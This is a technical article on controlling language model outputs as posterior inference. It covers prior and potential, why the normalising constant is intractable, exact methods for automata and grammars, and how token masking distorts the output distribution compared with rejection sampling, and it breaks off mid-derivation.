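# Controlling language model outputs as posterior inference: prior, likelihood and importance sampling

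## A language model as prior, a control signal as likelihood

Controlled generation is the task of getting a language model to write text with a property that its user wants. The property may concern form, such as a valid SQL query or a particular sentence structure, or content, such as a topic or a cheerful tone. One family of methods treats the task as Bayesian inference. The model's distribution over texts is the prior, and a score for the property is the likelihood. Together they define a posterior, which is the distribution of the model's text given that the property holds. These methods must then sample text from the posterior or an approximation of it. Other approaches to controlled generation retrain the model, or block and discard text that breaks the rules.

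### Strings and their probabilities

A language model represents text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often with more than 100,000 entries. Given any sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats with the longer sequence until it draws a special end-of-string token (EOS), which marks the end of the text.

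Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the finished string y, with tokens y₁ to yₙ:

p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁) × p(EOS | y)

Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024) complain in their lecture notes, *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, that many authors leave out the last factor. Without it, the product is the probability that a text begins with y, which is usually much larger than the probability that the text is exactly y.

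Strictly, a language model is a probability distribution over finite strings, so the probabilities of all finite strings must add up to 1. Next-token probabilities do not guarantee this. Cotterell and colleagues give the example of a coin whose first toss is fair. After heads, every later toss is heads, and after tails, each further step either shows tails or ends the sequence, with equal probability. The finite strings therefore have a total probability of only 1/2, and the other 1/2 goes to the infinite sequence of heads. Forcing EOS at some maximum length prevents this, and from here on we assume that p is a proper distribution.

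The running example is a very small model that writes two words and stops. The first word is "cold" with probability 0.9 or "light" with probability 0.1. After "cold", the second word is "rain" with probability 0.1 or "beer" with probability 0.9. After "light", it is "rain" with probability 0.8 or "beer" with probability 0.2. The most probable string is "cold beer", at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

### From Bayes' rule to potentials

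Suppose the user wants text with an attribute t, say positive sentiment, and has a classifier that estimates the probability φ(t | y) that a string y deserves that label. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of strings that have the attribute:

P(y | t) = p(y) φ(t | y) / Z(t), where Z(t) = Σ p(y) φ(t | y), summed over all strings y

*Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) uses the rule this way to sample sentences on a given topic. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard Bayesian names for the parts of the rule. The language model p(y) is the prior, φ(t | y) is the likelihood and P(y | t) is the posterior. The normalising constant Z(t) makes the posterior sum to 1. It is also the probability that a string drawn from the model has the attribute, and nobody can compute it exactly for a real model.

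The likelihood is a probability over labels for a fixed string, so it does not sum to 1 over strings, and any number of strings can score close to the maximum. In Xefteri and colleagues' application, the user supplies a syntax tree with gaps for the words, and the likelihood is the probability that a parser assigns to that tree for a given sentence. "There is always a chance" and "There is never a reason" both fit the same tree with a likelihood of 0.99. Their prior probabilities are 2.95 × 10⁻¹³ and 8.66 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the first sentence is about 3.4 times as probable as the second under the posterior. "There is clearly a big problem", which GPT-4 wrote when prompted with the same tree, contains an adjective that the tree has no place for, so its likelihood and posterior probability are both zero. Comparing the posterior probabilities of two sentences does not require Z, because it cancels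 in their ratio.

Nothing in the arithmetic requires φ to be a probability. Any function that gives each string a non-negative score will do, and researchers then usually call it a potential:

P(y) = p(y) φ(y) / Z, where Z = Σ p(y) φ(y)

The sum must be finite and greater than zero. An upper bound on φ is enough to make it finite, as Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) note in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*. It is greater than zero if the model can generate at least one string with a positive score.

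The simplest potentials are yes-or-no checks. A grammar check returns 1 if the string parses as valid SQL and 0 otherwise. A test case for code returns 1 if the program runs and gives the right answer. In one experiment, Loula and colleagues ran Python programs on a test case while the model was still writing them, and gave a score of zero to any that raised an error. They also list graded signals, such as the outcome of a simulation and another language model's critique of the code so far. The kinds of rewards that developers use in training can also serve as potentials. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) builds its potential from a rough measure of how risky an answer is, with a threshold that the user can tighten. Z is then the share of the model's probability on answers that pass the threshold.

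In the running example, let the constraint be that the string ends in "rain".

| String | Prior p(y) | Potential φ(y) | p(y)φ(y) | Posterior P(y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold beer | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cold rain | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.529 |
| light rain | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.471 |
| light beer | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here Z = 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.17, so without any control the model ends its string in "rain" 17% of the time. The posterior is the model's distribution over strings in those cases.

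A user with several requirements can multiply the potentials together. For database queries, Loula and colleagues combine a grammar check with a check that each column named in a query belongs to the table being queried. A string that scores zero on either check is excluded. Graded scores multiply in the same way. Suppose we keep the constraint on "rain" and add a sentiment classifier that gives "cold rain" a 0.2 chance of being positive and "light rain" 0.6. The products are 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.018 and 0.08 × 0.6 = 0.048, so Z falls to 0.066 and "light rain" now has 73% of the posterior.

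Multiplying yes-or-no checks is safe, because the product means that all of them passed. Multiplying classifier probabilities assumes that the labels are independent given the string. Two sentiment classifiers trained on much the same reviews violate this assumption. If each gives one string three times the likelihood of another, their product gives it nine times the likelihood, although the second classifier adds almost no information.

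### When the posterior is literal

With a yes-or-no constraint, "posterior" has its standard statistical meaning. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) defines it as the conditional probability that the model produces a string y, given that its output is valid. One could sample from this posterior by running the model repeatedly and discarding every string that fails the constraint, though this may take many runs.

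Using a classifier as the likelihood is also a true application of Bayes' rule, but to a joint distribution built from two separately trained models, a language model that generates a string and a classifier that labels it. The posterior is correct for strings that this classifier would label positive, but for strings that are in fact positive it is only as good as the classifier. If the classifier treats exclamation marks as evidence of a positive string, the posterior will favor strings that contain them.

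Other potentials are likelihoods only in a formal sense. If a critic scores text out of ten, a score of 8 is not the probability of anything. *Plug-and-Play Controllable Generation for Discrete Masked Models* (2024), which concerns models that fill in masked tokens in any order, uses a single formula for all these cases and lists the Bayesian posterior and the yes-or-no constraint as two applications of it. Loula and colleagues call the distribution a "global product of experts" and add that it can be interpreted as a posterior.

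A bounded potential that is a likelihood only in form can be made into a literal one. Doubling every score doubles Z and leaves P unchanged, so we can divide the potential by its maximum and treat the result as the probability that a coin lands heads for a given string. P is then the distribution of strings given heads. But the coin is invented, and someone still has to choose the scale of the scores, such as whether an 8 should count for twice as much as a 4 or four times as much. Probability theory determines the target distribution only after that choice is made.

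### What belongs to the prior

The prior is the distribution the program would sample from if there were no potential. It depends on the prompt as well as the model's parameters, since every next-token probability is conditional on the preceding text. Xefteri and colleagues point out that one may freely change the prior to express preferences that are independent of the property they want to control, using instructions, annealing (sharpening or flattening the distribution) or top-p filtering (keeping only the most probable next tokens). Each such change gives a different posterior, even with the same potential.

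A temperature setting T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and then rescales, so T = 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling. In the running example, this gives "cold" a probability of about 0.988 as the first word, and "rain" after it only 0.012. Z drops from 0.17 to 0.024, but the posterior probability of "cold rain" only falls from 0.529 to 0.512. Squaring the probabilities of whole strings would have raised it to 0.559, so it matters whether the temperature is applied to individual tokens or to whole strings.

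Truncation can do worse by removing every string the user wants. A top-p filter with a threshold of 0.85 keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches 0.85. That leaves only "cold" at the first step and only "beer" at the second. No string ending in "rain" is possible any more, so Z is zero and there is no posterior to sample from, even though the filter removes at most a tenth of the probability at each step.

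### What conditioning preserves

Conditioning the prior on a yes-or-no constraint sets the probability of every invalid string to zero and multiplies the probability of every valid string by the same number, 1/Z. The ratio between the probabilities of any two valid strings therefore does not change. For example, "cold rain" was nine-eighths as probable as "light rain" before conditioning and still is afterwards. Lipkin and colleagues observe that conditioning is the only method with this property. Fixed ratios among the valid strings, together with the requirement that their probabilities add up to 1, determine the whole distribution. Any other method of enforcing the constraint favours some valid strings over others for reasons that come from neither the model nor the constraint.

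The probabilities of individual tokens do change, sometimes greatly. "Cold" starts 90% of the model's strings but only 53% of those that end in "rain", because the model nearly always follows "cold" with "beer". Lipkin and colleagues give a starker example with two-letter strings. Their model starts with "a" 90% of the time and then almost always writes "b". Requiring the second letter to be "a" lowers the probability that the first letter is "a" from 0.9 to 0.083. A constraint on the end of a string can therefore change which first token is most likely, which is awkward for a program that writes from left to right.

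The posterior has a second characterisation, in terms of distance from the model. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) of a distribution A from a distribution B is the average log ratio of their probabilities, with the average taken under A:

KL(A ‖ B) = Σ A(y) log [A(y) / B(y)]

The KL divergence of A from B is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, and it is infinite if A ever produces a string that B cannot. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) look for the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the original model among all those that satisfy the user's constraints. For yes-or-no constraints, this distribution is again the posterior, which is the prior times the indicator of validity, divided by Z.

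For every valid string P(y)/p(y) is 1/Z, so the posterior's divergence from the model, which is the average log ratio, is −log Z. In the example that is −log 0.17, or 1.77 in natural logarithms. A system that always writes "cold rain" also meets the constraint every time, but its divergence from the model is −log 0.09, or 2.41. The extra 0.64 is the system's divergence from the posterior. Khalifa and colleagues give the general rule, a kind of Pythagorean theorem. For any distribution that satisfies the constraints, the divergence from the model equals the divergence from the posterior plus the posterior's divergence from the model.

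They want to stay close to the prior because systems optimised for a score alone tend to lose coherence and fluency as the score rises. This is a good argument to the extent that the prior's behaviour is worth keeping, but the posterior also inherits the prior's flaws unless the potential penalises them.

The same approach covers requirements on a whole collection of texts, which no check on single strings can express. For example, Khalifa and colleagues may want half of all texts to mention a female character. The distribution closest to the prior that meets such a requirement is proportional to p(y) exp(λf(y)), where f(y) is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if not, and we tune λ until the proportion is right. To make half the strings in the running example end in "rain", exp(λ) has to be 0.83/0.17, or about 4.9. Each "rain" string then gets a potential of 4.9 and each "beer" string a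 potential of 1. This is a posterior only in the formal sense, because the 4.9 is chosen to produce the desired proportion and is not evidence of anything.

### Where the formulation came from

Language models served as priors long before they could write readable text. In speech recognition, as Rosenfeld (1996) explains, the system receives an acoustic signal and looks for the sentence most likely to have produced it. An acoustic model supplies the probability of the signal given each candidate sentence, and the language model supplies each sentence's prior probability. The evidence is an actual recording, whereas in controlled generation it is a property someone wants the text to have. Because the speech recogniser only has to find the most probable sentence, it can ignore the normalising constant.

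The step from there to a reweighted language model came with whole-sentence exponential models, for which later work usually cites a 2001 paper by Rosenfeld, Chen and Zhu. Rosenfeld (2000), in *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling*, describes the motive. Almost all models of the time predicted one word from the words before it, and some facts about sentences are hard to state in that form: whether the sentence parses, whether it makes sense as a whole, even how long it is. The proposal was to take an existing model p₀ and multiply it by an exponential of weighted features of the complete sentence:

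P(y) = p₀(y) exp(λ₁f₁(y) + λ₂f₂(y) + …) / Z

This has the same form as the solution of Khalifa and colleagues twenty years later, with p₀ as the prior and the exponential as the potential, but here the features were meant to correct a weak model, and their weights came from data. In *Linguistic features for whole sentence maximum entropy language models*, Zhu, Chen and Rosenfeld (1999) parsed real text and text generated by a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, and kept the features whose frequencies differed significantly between the two texts. They found 6,798 such features on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, but the gains in prediction and speech recognition were small.

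Today the prior produces much better text, and the potential usually encodes a user's requirement. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo and Small Language Models* (2026) defines its target as the same product of a prior and a potential. Rare features also remain a difficulty. Training a whole-sentence model required drawing samples from it, and Rosenfeld thought the bottleneck was the rarity of the features rather than their number or the amount of data. For a yes-or-no constraint, this rarity is measured by Z, the probability that a sample from the prior satisfies the constraint.

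## Why the normalising constant cannot be computed

### A sum over every string

Z is the sum of p(y)φ(y) over every finite string. Each term is easy to compute, since one pass of the model over y gives p(y) and one evaluation of the potential gives φ(y), but there are infinitely many terms, and their sum can be infinite. For example, a model from Cotterell and colleagues has "a" as its only letter and stops with probability 1/2 at every step, so a string of n letters has probability (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹. If the potential multiplies a string's score by c for each letter, Z is 1/(2 − c) when c is below 2. With c = 1.5, Z is 2. With c = 2, every string contributes 1/2, so the sum is infinite. If the potential is bounded, Z is always finite, because it is the average of φ over strings drawn from the model.

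A length limit of n tokens makes the sum finite but still far too long to compute. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are about Vⁿ strings, so a vocabulary of 100,000 and a limit of 20 tokens give 10¹⁰⁰ terms. Even a simple constraint may barely shorten the sum. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that must end in the word "love". This fixes one token, but the sum still covers every possible opening, because the model has to process each opening to compute the probability that "love" follows it.

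A sum with many terms can still be easy to compute. The sum of p(y) over all strings has as many terms as Z, but it equals 1 by definition. Z is hard to compute only if it has no similar shortcut.

### Why generating token by token does not help

When a language model writes, it only has to normalise over the next token, never over whole strings. It would be convenient to sample from the posterior in the same way, and in principle this is possible. Cotterell and colleagues prove that next-token probabilities can express any distribution over finite strings. If s is the text so far and x a possible next token, the posterior's next-token probabilities are

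P(x | s) = p(x | s) × ψ*(sx) / ψ*(s)

Here ψ*(s) is the expected future score of s, the average of φ over completions of s sampled from the prior. For a yes-or-no constraint, it is the probability that the model satisfies the constraint if it continues from s without control. Before the first token, s is empty and every string is a possible completion, so ψ*(s) is Z.

In the running example, where the string must end in "rain", the expected future score is 0.1 after "cold" and 0.8 after "light", because those are the probabilities of "rain" as the next word. Averaging over the first word gives Z = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17. Under the posterior, the first word is therefore "cold" with probability 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.17 = 0.529. The second word is then "rain" with probability 0.1 × 1 / 0.1 = 1.

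The same averaging works for longer strings. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, write it as a one-step recursion:

ψ*(s) = Σ p(x | s) ψ*(sx), summed over all next tokens x

The recursion starts from finished strings, whose expected score is φ(y), and works backwards. The two-word model has only two first words to evaluate. In a real model, every prefix branches into V longer ones, so the recursion visits about Vⁿ strings before it can evaluate even the first token. Researchers therefore train networks to estimate ψ*, under names such as value function or, in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), twist function.

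Exact generation from the posterior by next-token probabilities is at least as hard as computing Z, even if a program could find those probabilities without computing ψ*. The program could generate one string y, multiply the next-token probabilities along the way to get P(y), and divide p(y)φ(y) by P(y) to get Z. For "cold rain", this gives Z = 0.09 / 0.529 = 0.17.

### A language model that counts solutions

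Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that no algorithm can compute Z efficiently in every case, under a standard assumption in the theory of computation. Their proof builds a language model around a logical formula, such as "(v₁ or v₂) and (v₂ or v₃)", whose m variables are each true or false. Checking whether one assignment of truth values satisfies the formula is easy, but counting how many of the 2ᵐ assignments satisfy it is a well-known hard problem called #SAT.

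The model's vocabulary consists of 0, 1, two filler tokens and EOS, and it writes as follows:

1. For the first m tokens, it writes 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. These bits spell out an assignment, and every assignment has probability 1/2ᵐ.
2. It then checks whether the bits satisfy the formula. If they do, it writes EOS with probability 1.
3. If they do not, it writes one of the two fillers, with probability 1/2 each, and then EOS.

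Counting EOS as a token, the string has length m + 1 if the bits satisfy the formula and m + 2 otherwise. Now let the constraint be that the length is exactly m + 1. Then

Z = (number of satisfying assignments) / 2ᵐ

The formula above has three variables and five satisfying assignments, so Z = 5/8. Multiplying Z by 2ᵐ gives the number of satisfying assignments, so anyone who could compute Z exactly could solve #SAT.

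This makes computing Z #P-hard. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems of counting solutions when a computer can check any single solution in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in #P. Such an algorithm would also determine whether a formula has any solution, which would prove that P = NP. Few computer scientists believe this statement, which says that every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly.

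The constraint in this proof is simple, since a program only has to count tokens to check it. The difficulty comes entirely from the model, whose next-token probabilities are individually easy to compute but depend on the whole text so far. The difficulty can also come from the potential instead. If the model writes m random bits and stops, and the potential checks whether they satisfy the formula, Z is the same fraction. Ahmed and colleagues accordingly call control by a neural classifier doubly hard, because neither the language model nor the classifier has a structure that would simplify the sum. They add that the problem remains intractable even if the classifier is a single artificial neuron.

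Pachet and Roy extend the result to lines of verse with a fixed number of syllables. A fixed length is the special case in which every token has one syllable. They also show that looking only for the most probable string, as speech recognisers do, is hard in general, even though it does not involve Z. Their model has two fillers so that a satisfying assignment leads to one string with probability 1/2ᵐ, while any other assignment leads to two strings with half that probability each. Anyone who finds the most probable string can therefore tell whether the formula has a solution.

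*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result about any model that might replace the original one. Suppose a model writes a puzzle and then a proposed solution, and the constraint is that the solution is correct. The posterior then gives positive probability to exactly the puzzles that have a solution. If a second model generated from this posterior token by token, we could tell whether a puzzle is solvable by checking whether the model gives the puzzle alone positive probability. So if deciding whether a puzzle is solvable is NP-hard, no model that computes next-token probabilities quickly can match this posterior exactly unless P = NP, however well it is trained.

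Both arguments concern writing from left to right, which can be harder than sampling a text as a whole. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives the example of documents that state a large number followed by its two prime factors. A program can easily produce them by multiplying two random primes, but a language model has to write the product first and then factor it. If factoring is hard, the output of any ordinary language model will differ almost completely from the true distribution once the numbers are large enough. So a posterior with intractable next-token probabilities may still be easy to sample some other way, though for most constraints nobody knows how.

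### Exact and approximate answers

Pachet and Roy's theorem rules out a fast algorithm that works for every model, including the worst case. That worst case is a model that evaluates logical formulas between tokens, which has little in common with one trained on web pages. Pachet and Roy suggest that their results explain why language models often miss a requested number of syllables by one. But a model that is bad at counting syllables would make the same mistake, so these misses are weak evidence that the worst case matters in practice.

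The theorem is also about exact computation, and for many purposes an estimate would do. Pradhan and Dagum (2013) distinguish two standards for an estimate in *Optimal Monte Carlo Estimation of Belief Network Inference*. An estimate has an absolute error of at most ε if it lies between Z − ε and Z + ε, and a relative error of at most ε if it lies between (1 − ε)Z and (1 + ε)Z.

It is easy to estimate Z with a small absolute error by drawing strings from the prior and averaging their scores. For potentials between 0 and 1, Chebyshev's inequality shows that 50,000 strings are enough to get within 0.01 of Z with at least 95% probability, regardless of the vocabulary, the length of the strings or Z itself. But if only one string in a million satisfies the constraint, an estimate of zero is also within 0.01 of Z, and it gives no information about which strings are valid.

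A fixed relative error takes more samples as Z shrinks. For a yes-or-no constraint, Pradhan and Dagum give a sufficient number of samples, where δ is the accepted probability of failure:

M = 4 ln(2/δ) / (Zε²)

For a relative error of 10% and a failure probability of 5%, this comes to about 8,700 samples in the running example, where Z is 0.17, and about 1.5 billion if Z is one in a million. The factor 1/Z is the average number of draws it takes to find one valid string, so sampling from the posterior by discarding invalid strings takes an average of 1/Z draws per sample.

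Generating from the posterior requires small relative errors, because the next-token formula divides one expected score by another. In the running example, suppose we estimate the expected score after "cold", which is really 0.1, with an absolute error of up to 0.1. The estimate can then be anything from 0 to 0.2. Even if the score after "light" is exactly right, the probability of starting with "cold" can be anything from 0 to 0.69, when it should be 0.53. With a relative error of up to 10%, the probability stays between 0.50 and 0.55.

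Even estimating Z to within a small relative error is NP-hard in the worst case. An estimate within 10% of Z is zero only when Z is zero, so for Pachet and Roy's model it would show whether the formula has a solution, which is NP-hard to decide. Relative approximation is also NP-hard for Bayesian networks, which are graphs of variables linked by conditional probabilities. *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2025) uses this result to show that finding compact models with the same guarantee is NP-hard too.

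Zhu and Lu prove a lower bound on sampling time without assuming P ≠ NP. They consider samplers that can draw next tokens from the model and look up a score for any partial string, where each new token changes the score by a factor of at most L. The probability that the sampler gives to any set of strings may be off by up to 1/3. Even so, the worst-case running time for strings of T steps grows at least in proportion to L^(2T/3). With L = 2 and T = 60, that is 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. In their hard cases, most of the posterior probability is on strings that share one particular opening, which the sampler has to find by trial and error. Samplers do better if the partial scores are good estimates of ψ*.

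### Cases with an exact answer

Some constraints are easy for any language model. If the text must begin with a given opening, Z is the probability of that opening, which is the product of its token probabilities. To sample from the posterior, a program supplies the opening and lets the model continue. In the running example, requiring the text to start with "light" gives Z = 0.1 with no further computation. A required ending is hard because its probability depends on earlier text that the model has not yet generated. Pachet and Roy point out that filling a gap in a text combines the two constraints, since the words before the gap add no difficulty but the words after it make the problem as hard as a required ending.

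Exact answers are also possible when both the model and the constraint have a small memory. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) uses hidden Markov models. Such a model is always in one of h hidden states, and the current state determines the probabilities of the next state and of the token it produces. The constraint is a deterministic finite automaton, which reads one token at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. An automaton that checks whether a text contains the phrase "gets cold" needs only three states: one for no progress, one for having just read "gets", and one for having found the phrase.

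The expected future score then depends only on the hidden state, the automaton's state and the number of tokens left. The recursion for ψ* can therefore fill in a table from the last position backwards, with one entry for each combination of these three instead of one for each prefix. Zhang and colleagues show that sampling n tokens this way takes time proportional to nmh², where m is the number of transitions in the automaton, so the time grows linearly with n instead of exponentially.

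When texts have no length limit, Cotterell and colleagues compute Z for finite-state models by inverting a matrix with one row per state, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states. The formula 1/(2 − c) for the one-letter model is the case with a single state. But the number of states can be huge. A trigram model needs a state for every possible pair of preceding words, so a vocabulary of 100,000 gives ten billion states. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, is technically finite-state too, because its context is limited. However, its states are all the texts that fit into the context, so the matrix would have as many rows as the original sum has terms.

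A finite automaton doesn't have enough memory to parse several programming and data languages, because their brackets and clauses can be nested. Parsers keep track of nesting with a stack, and the number of possible stacks grows exponentially with the depth. In *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models*, Scribner, Vergari and Belle (2026) avoid listing every stack by computing the probability of clearing each kind of item in each possible number of tokens. Because the parser must clear the stack from the top down to finish a valid string, they can combine these probabilities to get the probability for a whole stack. With a hidden Markov model as the prior and a fixed length, this gives exact future scores in polynomial time for the LR(k) grammars, which cover many formal languages, such as JSON and SQL.

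For nondeterministic automata, an exact answer can be hard to compute even when a good relative estimate is not. These automata may have several possible moves for the same token, and they accept a string if any sequence of moves leads to an accepting state. They can be exponentially smaller than equivalent deterministic automata, but they may accept one string along several routes, so adding up the routes counts that string more than once. Counting the accepted strings of a given length exactly is #P-complete (#P-hard and itself in #P). Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, instead sample possible endings and keep each one only along the first of its routes in a fixed order. For a hidden Markov model, this method estimates the future scores to any chosen relative error, with high probability, in polynomial time.

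These results for automata and grammars are about the hidden Markov model's own posterior. To control a large language model, Zhang and colleagues train a hidden Markov model on text sampled from it, then combine the hidden Markov model's future scores with the large model's next-token probabilities. The output always satisfies the constraint, but its distribution matches the large model's posterior only to the extent that the two models give each prefix the same probability of leading to text that satisfies the constraint.

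## The case for simpler methods: masking tokens or filtering whole strings

Most programs that control a language model's output are not designed to sample from the posterior. Some use token masking, which forbids invalid tokens while the model writes. Others let the model finish its text and then check or score the result. Masking takes little compute but changes the relative probabilities of the valid strings. Filtering finished strings can sample from the posterior exactly but may require very many drafts.

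### How masking works

Before each step, a masking program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid string. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. *GRID* (2026) describes the usual implementation, in which the program replaces the logits (the model's raw scores) of forbidden tokens with minus infinity, then converts all the logits to probabilities.

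The mask has to change as the text grows. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of a developer who wants JSON, a common format for structured data, with a single numeric field, "value". An opening brace is a valid first token, but it is no longer valid once the model has written `{"val`.

The simplest way to build a mask is to run a parser on every possible next token. This is slow because vocabularies are large. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3. For many constraints, however, a program can do nearly all of the work in advance.

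Regular expressions, which describe simple patterns such as dates, are the easiest case, because a program can turn them into finite automata. The valid tokens then depend only on the automaton's current state, so the program can list them once for each state and look up the list while the model writes. Outlines, a widely used masking tool, compiles constraints into automata (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *The Parser Already Knows*).

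Grammars need a parser with a stack, and there are too many possible stacks to list. But many tokens are valid or invalid whatever lies deeper in the stack. *XGrammar-2* (2026) explains that the earlier tool XGrammar caches these tokens and checks only the others while the model writes. Li, Dong and colleagues build an automaton that reads the stack and returns the complete mask, so their program does one check per step, regardless of vocabulary size. It computes masks for programming languages up to 700 times faster than earlier methods, and the model writes almost as fast as it does without constraints. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) reports that a leading grammar engine timed out on some tasks with other complex grammars. Grouping tokens that the grammar treats alike made these tasks feasible, though generation took 1.2 to 2 times as long as it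 does without constraints.

These shortcuts compile a formal description of the constraint, so they can't be used when the only test is to run a program and see whether it crashes. Lipkin and colleagues therefore draw a token and check only that token. If it fails, they remove it and draw again from the rest. The accepted token has the same distribution as under a full mask, and finding it usually takes far fewer checks.

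### The strongest case for masking

Masking requires generating only one string, which can take less time than generating an unconstrained one. When Özgü and colleagues had the model Mistral-7B write logical formulas, generation took 2.97 seconds per string with masking and 3.40 seconds without constraints, presumably because the masked strings were shorter.

Masking also achieves reliability that is hard to get from training. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o to follow complicated schemas, which describe the fields and types a developer wants. The model succeeded on 93% of the company's benchmark, and masking raised this to 100%. Masking is now a standard feature of commercial models. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the documentation for its current models, describes the same procedure, in which the service compiles the developer's schema into a grammar, keeps the grammar for 24 hours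 and uses it to mask tokens. The service does not support constraints that take a lot of computation to compile or that its grammars do not express, such as recursive schemas and minimum values for numbers.

If the model usually satisfies the constraint without masking, the masked distribution is also close to the posterior. Masking never lowers the probability of a valid string, because removing other tokens can only raise the probabilities of those that remain. The posterior doesn't lower it either, since it divides the string's prior probability by Z, which is at most 1. Both distributions therefore give each valid string at least its prior probability. These prior probabilities add up to Z, so the distributions differ only in how they allocate the remaining 1 − Z, and their probabilities for any set of strings differ by at most 1 − Z. If the model follows a given schema 99% of the time,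 the two probabilities differ by at most one percentage point.

### How masking distorts the distribution

In the running example, where the string must end in "rain", Z is only 0.17. Both first words can lead to a valid string, so the mask allows both, and the model generates "cold" with its usual probability of 0.9. The mask then blocks "beer", so the next word is always "rain".

| String | Prior | Masking | Posterior |
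|---|---|---|---|
| cold rain | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.529 |
| light rain | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.471 |

Masking makes "cold rain" nine times as probable as "light rain", although the model finds them almost equally likely. The reason is that masking rescales at every step, and by a different amount for each prefix. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be the total probability of the permitted tokens at each step along a string y. The probability of y under masking is then

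Q(y) = p(y) / (L₁ × L₂ × …)

The posterior, by contrast, divides every valid string's probability by the same Z. With masking, the permitted tokens for "cold rain" have a total probability of 1 at the first step and 0.1 at the second, so Q = 0.09 / 0.1 = 0.9. For "light rain" the second total is 0.8, so Q = 0.08 / 0.8 = 0.1. The more probability the mask removes while a string is generated, the more it inflates that string's probability. Masking gives the posterior only if the product of the L's is the same for every valid string.

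Özgü and colleagues illustrate the problem with strings of five binary digits. The constraint allows 00000 and all sixteen strings that start with 1. If the model picks each digit at random, every valid string should have a probability of 1/17. Under masking, half of all outputs are 00000, because the first digit is 0 half the time and the mask then forces the remaining digits to be 0.

In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a code model for the PyTorch function that computes the rank of a matrix. The model's most probable answer was "matrix_rank", at 57.44%, but PyTorch 2.0 no longer has a function of that name. The correct answer, "linalg.matrix_rank", was second, at 19.21%. Masking allowed the model to start with "matrix" because other valid functions start that way too. After "matrix_", the mask removed "rank", which had 99.59% of the probability, and most of the rest was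 on "power". The result was "matrix_power", a different operation. Its probability rose from 0.20% to 57.70%, while that of the correct function hardly changed. Under the posterior, the correct function would be about 96 times as probable as "matrix_power".

The damage varies greatly between constraints. On 14 grammars for logical formulas, Özgü and colleagues estimate that the KL divergence of the posterior from the masked distribution ranges from 0.006 to 0.522 and averages about 0.16. In the running example it is 0.45. However, Özgü and colleagues compare the two distributions only on valid strings that appeared among 1,000 unconstrained samples, and they rescale both to sum to 1 on those strings. Their measure can therefore miss the damage when masking puts much of its probability on strings that the model rarely generates, as with "matrix_power".

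### Dead ends

Masking distorts the output most when each token is permitted but the tokens together lead to a point where no good continuation is left. Lipkin and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which no word may have more than five letters. A masked model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule. The obvious continuation is "age", but the mask blocks it because "mortg" already has five letters. The permitted tokens, such as a space or a full stop, all have tiny probabilities, but the program must choose one, so the nonsense word stays in the text. The posterior gives such a sentence very low probability, because the prior rarely puts a space after "mortg".

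An exact mask always leaves at least one valid way to finish, however strange. But for some constraints, nobody can compute an exact mask quickly. Suppose the model writes random bits that must satisfy a logical formula. Computing an exact mask requires checking at every step whether the formula still has a solution, which is NP-hard. A faster mask might forbid a bit only when it directly violates one of the formula's clauses, but the program can then reach a prefix that has no valid completion.

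Masked text may also fail to end. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that masked models sometimes repeat themselves forever, smaller models more often than larger ones. Penalising repetition can help, but the paper notes that it does not remove the underlying distortion. Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's Ted Sanders, who says that with Structured Outputs "failures are rarer but more catastrophic", because a confused model can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that the formal guarantee applies only to completed strings and does not ensure that the text will end or make sense. Anthropic warns that a response which reaches the token limit may not match the schema, and advises developers to retry with a higher limit.

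### Rejection sampling

Filtering avoids all of these distortions. In its simplest form, rejection sampling, a program draws a complete string from the model, checks it and starts again if it fails. To see that this samples from the posterior, consider a valid string y. The probability that the first k drafts fail and the next one is y is (1 − Z)ᵏ p(y). Adding this up over all k gives

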